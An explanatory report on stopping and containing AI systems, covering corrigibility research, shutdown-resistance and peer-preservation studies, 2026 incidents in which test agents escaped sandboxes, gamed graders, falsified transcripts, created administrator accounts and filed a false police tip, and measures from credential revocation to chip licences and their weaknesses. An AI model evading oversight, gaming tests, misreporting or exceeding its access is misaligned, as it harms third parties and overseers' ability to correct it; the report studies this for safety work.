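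Orseau and Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do. Some common learning methods already meet this definition, including Q-learning, which estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, even if somebody forces it to do something else. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually came next, so forced stops lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

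The result applies only to what an agent learns from past interruptions, not to an agent that reads an email about tomorrow's shutdown and works out that the shutdown would spoil its plans. It also doesn't cover Palisade's models, which reacted to a single warning they read rather than learning to resist from repeated shutdowns during the test.

### Four conditions that nobody has met together

In 2015, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Armstrong set out a fuller standard they called corrigibility. As Thorstad lists the conditions, a corrigible agent tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system as the system changes.

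Most of the experiments above test only part of the first condition. An agent could stop whenever someone pressed the shutdown button and still do nothing if the button came loose.

Soares and his colleagues looked for a goal that would produce this behaviour. One idea was to compensate the agent so that it expected to do equally well whether or not anyone pressed the button, and so had nothing to gain from interfering. But such an agent would also have no reason to keep the button working, or to build one into the systems it creates. They concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

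### An agent with no view on how long it runs

Elliott Thornley sets a somewhat weaker requirement, which is that an agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise do its work competently. He had proved that agents with ordinary preferences will usually try to influence whether the button is pressed, so he proposes removing some of those preferences.

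Unlike an ordinary agent, which compares all the outcomes it could bring about, Thornley's agent compares only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It prefers a good two-hour run to a bad two-hour run, but it has no preference between running for two hours and running for five. It would therefore give up nothing to postpone a shutdown. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents towards this behaviour in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays the end of the game. The agents learned to choose between short and long games almost at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either.

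Thorstad objects that this makes agents worse at their jobs. If the short game offers one coin and the long game 100, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100. Thornley's agent presses it half the time and averages about 50. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who evades taxes because he will be richer whether or not he is jailed, ignoring that evasion makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the drawback, but it affects only tasks where the agent can extend its own running time, and an operator might reasonably want to make that decision. A method that works for collecting coins in a small grid may also fail in a model that runs a company's servers.

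### An AI that wants to be turned off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Vincent Conitzer proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal. An AI with only this goal would be useless. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes an agent from a 2016 paper that seeks shutdown at the first opportunity. Conitzer therefore proposes making the off switch hard to reach and giving the AI a second goal of being helpful if it fails to switch itself off.

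The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes. Engineers make the outer one as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weaker, and they put the off switch just outside the inner one. They design the inner sandbox so that any worrying ability would let the AI out of it. For example, they could set up a web page that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted internet access, or learned to manipulate people into visiting pages for it, could then achieve its main goal, being shut down, by getting that page loaded. It would not need to use its new ability for anything else.

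According to the paper, the design works only under strong assumptions. Engineers must foresee every dangerous ability and connect each one to the switch. Abilities must grow gradually enough that a weaker AI trips the switch before a dangerous one exists. The AI must actually have the goal its developer intended. And people must stop building stronger systems once one has shut itself down. The last assumption may be the least realistic, because a company whose product kept switching itself off would be tempted to make the switch harder to reach.

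### Copies, modified copies and successors

An exact copy has the same weights, so it will respond to a stop request in the same way under the same conditions. But a copy on someone else's computer may run under different conditions, and whether a model accepts shutdown depends partly on its instructions and the program around it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance rose from 7% to 100% when only its instructions were changed. A copy that starts with a different prompt and no record of its operator's signature is closer to the tests without signatures, where Qwen carried on nearly half the time. Even a copy that would comply with a stop request won't stop if nobody knows where to send it.

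Even rare failures to stop matter when there are many copies. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to stop in 0.3% of the tests in the table. If 1,000 copies each independently had that chance of continuing, there would be only about a 5% chance that they all stopped, and on average three would keep running. A second request might stop those three, unless whatever made them continue the first time was still present. Shutdown also removes the copies that comply and leaves any that resist still running, and those may be able to make more copies.

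People can cheaply remove trained refusals from open-weight models, so someone who wanted an AI that ignored stop requests could presumably make one the same way. Further training for an innocent purpose might also weaken a model's disposition to accept being turned off, but theorists disagree about how much weakening to expect.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár showed in 2023 that if training puts no limits on an agent's goals in new situations, most of the goals it could have learned would lead it to avoid shutdown in those situations. Thorstad rejects the assumption that training sets no such limits. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one, and he expects that a model that has learned to honour requests to stop will also honour them in new situations.

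Anthropic's experiments partly support both sides. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenes like the blackmail test, but misbehaviour across three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI only advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, matched the best of these results and also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit. Good behaviour can evidently extend far beyond the training examples, as Thorstad expects. But Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenes like the test and almost never blackmailed, still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

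A model that accepts its own shutdown may still protect another model. Yujin Potter and colleagues found this behaviour in a study reported by Fortune in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed it in five models. In one scenario, an agent had to clear files from a server that also held another model's weights, and some agents moved the weights elsewhere to save them. Models did more to protect a colleague they had worked well with. They protected human employees facing dismissal about as much, so the cause doesn't seem to be loyalty to other AIs. Whatever the cause, the behaviour is still a problem for an operator trying to delete every copy.

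An AI that helps to build its successors may also interfere with their training. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put 12 models in a fictional AI lab as research agents. Each had to carry out a training run that would change another model in a way the agent had earlier objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once. The other ten models never hid one in 200 runs, though most of them sometimes blocked or altered the work without permission and then told the team. The results show that a model can override people's decisions about what the next model should be like, but the rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen in real laboratories, because the researchers had searched for a scenario that would produce this behaviour and Gemini often suspected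 a test.

Corrigibility explicitly covers an AI's successors, because it requires the agent to preserve people's ability to correct the system as it changes. An AI whose main goal is its own shutdown has no such requirement, and it might create other systems to make sure it stayed off. Thornley's agent has no preference about how long it runs, but that alone doesn't determine whether it would start a second agent to finish its task. A developer who relied on either of the last two designs would still need to inspect each new system and prevent the AI from starting uninspected ones.

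## What did the security incidents of 2026 show about stopping AI agents?

OpenAI took a week to find out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its staff could then stop the agents, because the models were still running on OpenAI's own computers. Anthropic later disclosed smaller incidents, including one that went unnoticed for two months. In these cases, people had much more trouble noticing a problem than stopping an agent.

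### How the agents got out

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to see the most they could do. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but all of them could download software from one internal server that could reach the internet.

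The trouble began in training, two months before the break-in. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the software server asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and began to reply. By late May, some agents had also found a way to make the server fetch web pages for them, and in late June they gave themselves administrator rights on it. Agents used the server so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, repaired the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight.

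On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on its task started a new message board by creating folders whose names were messages. METR, which investigated the incident with the AI safety group Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on this board and more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Agents assigned one another jobs and developed rules for vetoing risky plans. About 700 agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of them ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

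On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login details exposed online. The next day, agents combined these with previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Within 13 hours of taking control of a single program there, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They copied private test data, source code and more credentials.

### What the agents wanted

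The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first public account that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR found that they mainly wanted clues about how to fool an additional grader, which OpenAI did not in fact use. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret strings without solving the tasks, and they could have submitted these for full marks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the additional grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating.

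The agents don't seem to have been protecting themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs or ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the others. One went ahead after another agent asked whether it would accept "permadeath". This fits evidence from shutdown experiments that current models prioritize tasks over survival, though here some agents put the group's project ahead of their own task. Nobody ordered the agents to stop during the attack, so the incident did not test whether they would have obeyed.

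Agents did not report one another to humans either. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join. But METR searched its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found at most six, none of which did so. METR had only six days on site to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it relied heavily on AI for the analysis. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and says it can't rule out that the model misled it.

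### What OpenAI saw, and when

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Traced the activity to ExploitGym, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An unauthorised administrator account on the crashed server | Rebuilt the server and resumed testing two days later |
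| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the test five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents |

Of the five conditions for a forced shutdown, notice failed most clearly. Staff saw signs of trouble three times before the break-in without recognising how serious they were. The responders on 27 June knew that agents had improvised a message board and were using the software server to reach other parts of the network. They could have stopped the test that day, but may have let it continue because security teams expect strange traffic from a hacking test.

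This could also count as a failure of willingness, although OpenAI's account does not describe anyone who wanted to stop the test and was overruled. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Once it understood what had happened, it accepted major delays, including the two-week pause in training and a hold on its biggest planned run that was still in place in late August.

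Hugging Face did better with less information, cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they first got in.

### Stopping the agents

Much of the attack had already ended by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, at least one assumed the errors came from an overloaded server and decided to wait.

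The lockout protected Hugging Face but did not stop the agents, which were still running at OpenAI. On 13 July, agents there stole the key that the software server used to approve administrators, and left a copy where other agents could read it. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the key and made themselves administrators. Shutting down every agent in the first group during those six days would not have stopped the second group, because the key would still have been there. A complete shutdown therefore has to include searching for the keys, accounts and notes that agents leave behind.

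The security tool raised the alert at 12:03 on 19 July. By 14:43, agents had read 956 passwords and other secrets, including credentials for that tool. They then took control of the machine that hosted the software server and gained administrator access to a whole cluster of research computers. Staff began stopping the test at 17:37, and in the early hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI does not describe the agents trying to silence the security tool or lock staff out. Agents that wanted to stay running might have tried both, and these agents had some of the access they would have needed.

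OpenAI knew where its test was running and kept control of those machines, so it met the location and reach conditions throughout. Hugging Face met neither condition and could reach only its own servers.

Shutting down every copy took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that everything using the experimental model's family was shut down. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference on the model and others derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more version that it had since found in light use. OpenAI had full control of its own hardware, yet it needed ten days from the first alert to find the last running copy.

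There is no public evidence that the model's weights left OpenAI's hardware. OpenAI lists what the agents took from Hugging Face and what they reached on OpenAI's own network, and neither list includes model weights. The agents did run small programs on Hugging Face's servers, but these only carried out instructions and could not have run the model. OpenAI has since moved the weights to restricted storage and begun changing their encryption keys, which would be a sensible precaution either way. However, OpenAI does not say outright in its technical report that no weights left, and the agents held many credentials by the end.

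The incident is mainly evidence of how slowly a developer may notice a problem. It provides little evidence about how hard it would be to remove an AI that had spread, because no copies are known to have run elsewhere.

### OpenAI's new emergency procedure

A rule introduced after this incident gives OpenAI's staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. Had the rule applied on 19 July, and had the first alert counted as severe, staff would have had to pause the activity by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

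The alert of 27 June is a harder test for the rule because the alert was real but the responders could explain it, and people easily mistake an explanation for an all-clear. OpenAI is therefore also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The new procedure will specify who may pause or end a run and who may approve restarting it.

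OpenAI had its reasoning monitors before the incident but wasn't running them on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that OpenAI now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or testing. The company is also building software to halt every test of a given kind at once, and to end a test if the staff on call don't answer. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe issues. That would remove the person who might recognise a false alarm, so OpenAI may have to accept more interrupted research.

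An automatic shutdown also depends on accurate records. In July, the agents wrote openly about cheating, which made their reasoning easy to monitor. But they also developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found such falsified entries in at least 96 of its transcripts, all apparently small tests aimed at a grader the agents imagined. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs or different attempts.

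### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic had its own incidents that summer. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that several of its models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reported that only the newest model Anthropic tested stopped once it recognised that it was attacking a real company. Anthropic said that even this model "went further before stopping than we would want".

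On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes further cases. Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal.

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that on 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden filling in forms.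 The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic could locate and reach the model, because it was running in the company's own test. But nobody knew about the tip until after the model had sent it. Even a perfect kill switch would have been useless by then, because any harm would have come from a single form that took moments to submit.

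For actions this quick, a check has to come before the action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting online. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is already a small-scale shutdown that doesn't wait for a human decision. The program would probably have missed the police tip, though, since Haiku was supposed to be online and was using a website in an ordinary way. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

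### Warning shot or lax security?

Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act soon after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and one of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, warns that it "might be the last one we get". But the computer scientist Vishal Misra and the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade blame the incident on lax security.

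A lot of evidence supports the lax-security view. OpenAI gave supposedly isolated agents a shared login to a shared server with internet access. It left its best monitors off and restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over that server. When it later reran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding program, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some tests. Anthropic's July incidents had an even simpler cause, an internet connection that should not have been there. Anthropic reviewed recent tests that had used its own sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking out to reach off-limits outside systems.

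But better routine security might not have been enough. OpenAI's repairs to the server kept the agents offline for less than a day of testing. The agents also used flaws that neither the server's maker nor Hugging Face knew about, so neither could have patched them beforehand. A company can limit the damage from unknown flaws, for example by giving agents no shared server, but that makes the agents less useful for research.

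Misra's other point, that the agents did what they were trained to do, is also less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI had not meant to train them to behave this way and did not realise that it had. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training by cheating or by probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the experimental model. Open access doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour either, since Anthropic's newest model eventually stopped when it recognised a real target and the others did not.

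The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, since OpenAI's own warning is about what agents can do "without proper safeguards". The two sides differ over whether ordinary good security would be enough to contain the next generation of agents. The July incident can't settle this, because OpenAI combined unusually persistent agents with weak isolation. A similar break-in at a company that had isolated its agents properly and kept its monitors on would be much stronger evidence for the warning-shot view. If companies with these protections go a year or two without such a break-in while their models keep improving, Misra and Guerrero-Saade will look right.

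## How could an AI on known hardware be contained or stopped?

A company that knows which machines an AI is running on, as OpenAI did in July 2026, can take measures ranging from restricting one program to cutting the electricity to a building. Narrow measures do the least damage, but they depend on software that an AI in charge of security may control. Broad measures depend less on that software, but they affect more people and usually require help from more organisations.

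*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges the measures in six steps: detecting the problem, revoking the AI's credentials or voluntarily disconnecting it from the network, stopping the model, shutting down the data centre, forcing outside companies to cut the network links, and disconnecting the building from the electricity grid. It concludes that US officials could not lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI fast enough, and that the grid is "at best a weak backstop" in any case.

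### An AI that its developer can't turn off

The Brown paper studies a moderate emergency because officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened. In its scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading closed model and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the agent in a colocation centre, a building where many companies rent space for their computers. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or the machines it runs on.

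Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself through the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list of them. It begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent supplies false logs.

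Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why people might reach the last rung. The developer may be unwilling or unable to act. The AI may have turned the firm's credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people involved may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. All four are very unlikely to happen together by chance, but a capable AI could bring them about by deceiving or pressuring the people who would order a shutdown.

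Having many safeguards is less reassuring if one adversary is working to disable all of them. Five measures that each failed 20% of the time would all fail together about once in 3,000 emergencies if their failures were independent, but an adversary targeting all five makes that assumption unsafe.

### Sandboxes

An operator sets up a sandbox before the AI starts, so nobody has to make a decision in an emergency. The lightest kind, a container, keeps programs apart but lets them share one operating system. A virtual machine gives each program its own operating system, which leaves fewer shared parts to attack. The strongest kind is a separate computer with no network connection.

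A sandbox works only if its barriers have no flaws and its operator has left no openings. Openings are hard to avoid because an AI needs them to do useful work. OpenAI's agents got out through the server that supplied their software. A customer-facing model can't run on a disconnected computer, because customers have to reach it. A sandbox would help even less in the Brown scenario, because the firm built its agent to operate on other people's networks.

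### Limits on outgoing data

Under a limit on outgoing data, the shortest possible transfer time is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so:

*at 10 gigabits per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes*

*at 100 megabits per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours*

The limit on outgoing data takes effect immediately, but it only gives people more time to notice the copying. If a company takes ten days to detect an intrusion, which is the median, it would have to keep total outflow to about 9 megabits per second. Small models are harder to protect this way. The 119-gigabyte model in Palisade's replication tests would take about 2.6 hours to copy out at 100 megabits per second, and just over a day at 10.

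Limits this low are more practical than they sound because text takes up very little space. A server producing 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends only 0.32 megabits per second. Sending a terabyte file at that speed would take more than nine months. But a thousand such servers, each sending a different part of the file, could finish in about seven hours. The limit therefore has to cover the site's total output, and a busy site needs some other way to tell answers from weights.

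Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced early limits of this kind to protect its model weights. These limits work only if all outgoing data passes through the equipment that enforces them. An AI that administers that equipment could raise the limit, and a person could carry the data out on a portable drive. A limit on data leaving the building also doesn't prevent the AI from starting more copies inside.

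### Revoking credentials

Revoking credentials cuts the AI off from accounts and tools while leaving the computers running. The developer, the firm using the AI or a cloud company can do this in seconds, although temporary credentials may work until they expire. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, which Scribner describes, blocks the credentials an agent needs, and MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That can be true only of access the product controls.

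The usual weakness in containment is an incomplete list of what to shut off. In the Brown scenario, the agent's extra accounts would look to each supplier like a paying customer's ordinary accounts. OpenAI's staff faced a similar problem in July with the administrator accounts that agents had created for themselves.

Companies can reduce this problem by issuing credentials that expire after, say, an hour. Staff can then cut off the agent by refusing to renew them, and even credentials they have forgotten about stop working within the hour. But this only works if the agent can't issue new credentials, and an agent that managed the company's security would be able to.

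### Stopping the model

Whoever runs the model can usually end every running copy within minutes through the software that manages the machines, as long as that software still carries out commands. In the Brown scenario, the firm runs the model. The developer can cancel the firm's licence, but this doesn't affect the machines because the firm already has the weights. The firm could stop the agent if it knew there was a reason to.

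### Shutting the facility

Data centre staff can disconnect a customer's machines by hand. This takes a few minutes if they know which machines to disconnect; otherwise, they may have to shut down a room or the whole building. Many data centres have an emergency power-off control that cuts the computers off from the batteries and generators as well as the grid. The building's operator can therefore cut power more completely than the electricity company can, and is harder for an AI to block than a software administrator.

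Colgan and colleagues warn that the operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A colocation company sells uninterrupted power, and some of its other customers may be running hospital records or payment systems in the same room. It may hesitate to shut them down because it could have to pay for the damage if the warning was mistaken. An AI could exploit this caution by sending false reassurances or many false alarms.

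All of this requires knowing where the machines are, and failing to find them is one of the paper's five failure modes for a power shutdown. The two servers that a terabyte model might need would draw only about 20 kilowatts. According to Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, is drafting rules to register the owners and operators of large computing sites. The register would help in an emergency, but it would cover only sites of at least 50 megawatts, about 2,500 times the power those two servers use.

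### Cutting the network links

If the operator won't act, outside companies could cut the building's connections to the internet. These companies include transit providers, which carry traffic between networks, and internet exchanges, where networks meet. A technician could close one link in minutes, but the model would stay connected until every link was closed. After that, it would keep running but could no longer send instructions, receive money or copy itself elsewhere.

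Suppose a building has six links, and the company running each one has an independent 95% chance of closing it in time. The chance that all six close in time would be only about 74%. A single remaining link of 100 megabits per second could carry a terabyte of weights out within a day. An unrecorded mobile or satellite connection might be enough.

Colgan and colleagues add that the legal powers available to compel such a disconnection are unsuitable, untested or both. But disconnection has one advantage over the earlier measures, because the agent's firm doesn't control most of the equipment. An AI that had taken over the firm's security would still have to break into several other companies to stop them from closing their links.

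### Cutting the power

Disconnecting a data centre from the grid is the bluntest of these measures, but it may leave the AI running because batteries take over at once and diesel generators follow. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, has recorded three large transfers of data-centre demand to backup power in Virginia since 2024. In July 2024 and February 2025, data centres moved about 1,500 megawatts without warning, PJM reported. On 22 July 2026, a line in northern Virginia failed, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. Safety equipment isolated the fault correctly, but the data centres reacted to the voltage disturbance. About 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of demand on PJM's system, left the grid within two minutes and returned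 within half an hour.

Nobody had ordered those data centres off the grid, but a deliberate disconnection would trigger the same backup systems. Power Magazine describes the July transfer as a clean success for the data centres, since the equipment did what its owners had set it to do.

Backup power can also last a long time. Edison's *Virginia Data Center Ran Diesel Generators for 24 Hours* describes a site that ran on diesel for nearly a day, long enough to send out a terabyte of data at 100 megabits per second. Fuel deliveries could keep the generators running longer, and a site that generates all its own electricity has no grid connection to cut.

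American officials already take data centres off the grid when electricity is short, but they expect the computers to keep working. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their generators so that residents could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). A 2025 Texas law allows power cuts to data centres in emergencies. According to The Spokesman-Review, legislators wanted to prevent a repeat of the deaths during the 2021 winter storm, when people lost electricity. These powers are meant to protect the electricity supply and may not help against a dangerous AI system.

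A power cut works only if someone also disables the batteries and generators. That normally requires getting into the building, and someone inside could use the emergency power-off instead. Cutting the grid connection is therefore most useful at smaller sites with little backup power, or as a way to start draining the backup supply while officials find a way in.

Cutting off many large sites at once would also leave power stations producing more electricity than anyone is using, which makes voltage and frequency rise. PJM needed nine minutes to bring its system back within limits in July. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warns grid operators about sudden losses of this kind. Officials could avoid most of the danger by disconnecting sites in stages, but that would give the AI more time.

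### The route through the courts

US electricity law has no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules also weren't designed for a machine in one place suddenly endangering people thousands of miles away. The Brown paper's failure modes include several caused by legal and institutional uncertainty, as well as problems of location and backup power.

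If the companies involved refuse to act, Colgan and colleagues think a court order is the realistic way to force a shutdown. An order could overcome a data-centre operator's reluctance, and the operator could then switch off the backup power as well. But getting one might take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases, so much of the delay would probably come earlier, while lawyers worked out which building to name, what evidence they had and which law applied.

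A company that complied would be much faster, as Anthropic was when it withdrew two models in June. The government's order did not require anyone to find a hidden agent or cut off other businesses in the same building. The Brown scenario is harder on both counts, and the paper that describes it criticizes current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

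The paper covers only American law and only agents that can't quickly set themselves up elsewhere. According to the paper, some agents seem able to move to almost any device, and pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Better legal powers would make it faster to issue the order but not to detect the agent.

### Controls built into the chips

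A control built into each AI chip could stop a model even if the model had backup power and its operator refused to cooperate. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid "operating license". Scribner notes that versions of the necessary technology already exist, but that the think tank thought they needed strengthening against determined attempts to bypass them. The think tank also said countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate to put the control in every leading AI chip.

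With an expiring licence, the issuer signs a message that allows a particular chip to run for a set time or perform a set number of calculations. A protected part of the chip checks the signature and counts down the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows drastically until it receives a new licence. The chip doesn't need a constant internet connection, but it can keep running until its current licence runs out. If a million chips had 30-day licences with evenly spread renewal dates and the issuer stopped renewing them, half the chips would stop within 15 days and all of them within 30.

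A keep-alive signal acts as a licence that lasts a very short time. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop working without one. This would be fast enough for most emergencies, but it would also cause interruptions. Even a signalling service that worked 99.99% of the time would be down for about 53 minutes a year, and chips that stopped after a minute without a signal could shut down during almost any fault. Having chips wait an hour before stopping would prevent most of these accidental shutdowns, but it would also let a rogue AI run for another hour.

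An AI can defeat a stop command by blocking it, which is easy if it manages the network, but blocking a keep-alive signal only makes the chip stop sooner. To keep the chip running, the AI would have to forge the signal's signature, steal the signing key or tamper with the chip.

The same feature helps attackers cause an outage, since they only need to block the messages. Someone who stole the signing key could also keep a forbidden system running. Mistakes could be just as harmful. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An error in a licensing system that covered most AI chips could interrupt far more of the economy, and an AI that controlled the licensing servers could threaten to cause such an interruption deliberately.

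Governments might misuse the switch as well. A government that controlled the signing key could shut off the chips of a foreign rival, a company it disliked or an ally in a trade dispute. Requiring several parties to sign each licence would make misuse harder, but any one of them could then cause a shutdown by refusing. If any three of five signatures were enough, no single party could stop the chips or keep them running. But three parties would have to stop signing before the chips shut off, which could take longer in a crisis.

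In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building kill switches into chips, saying they would give hackers a permanent weakness to attack and damage trust in American technology. He distinguished them from features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, which the owner controls. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to worry, because Chinese regulators had just summoned it to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked or disabled remotely.

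The security objection is strong against secret controls but weaker against a published design that outsiders can inspect, since phones and game consoles already check digital signatures before running software. But attackers have broken many of those checks, and they would have more to gain from breaking this design.

Later designs, such as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), try to address some of these concerns. A separate secure processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case and enforce rules that several parties had agreed on. The rules could be narrower than an on-off switch, for example by limiting how many chips can work together. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check the location of exported advanced chips, but not a way to stop them on command.

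It is uncertain how soon any of this could work. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave their highest rating for technical readiness to controls installed at data centres, including kill switches for chips. They gave their lowest rating, which meant that not even a functional prototype existed, to controls built into the chips. Models that run only on particular hardware, which would make stolen weights much less useful, also got the lowest rating. Chips already in use would still lack built-in controls, because owners keep them for years and could not add a tamper-resistant part later.

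A licensed chip also can't easily distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Unless the chip can identify the software it is running, withdrawing its licence stops everyone's work on it. On known hardware, this is little more precise than shutting down the facility, though it can be much faster.

### What each measure depends on

The last two columns cover the two dangers separately, so only measures that work in both columns could work against an AI with both advantages.

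| Measure | What it assumes | If the AI manages its own security | If the AI has copies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The barriers have no flaws or forgotten openings | Fails if the AI can change the settings; a physically separate computer still holds | Does nothing about copies already outside |
| Limit on outgoing data | All data passes through the limit, and someone notices in time | Fails unless separate equipment enforces it | Too late for those copies, but can slow new ones |
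| Revoking credentials | People know about every credential, or all of them expire soon | Likely to fail, since the AI can issue more | Works for any copy using a revoked account |
| Stopping the model | The management software obeys, and the right company gives the order | May fail | Stops only the copies that company runs |
| Shutting the facility | Staff know the building and are willing to act | Works if staff can disconnect the machines by hand | Stops only the copies in that building |
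| Cutting network links | Outside companies find and close every link | Mostly works, because other companies control the links | Isolates the original, but the other copies carry on |
| Cutting grid power | The site has little backup power, and officials have the authority | Works only where backup power is missing or runs out | Stops only the copies at that site |
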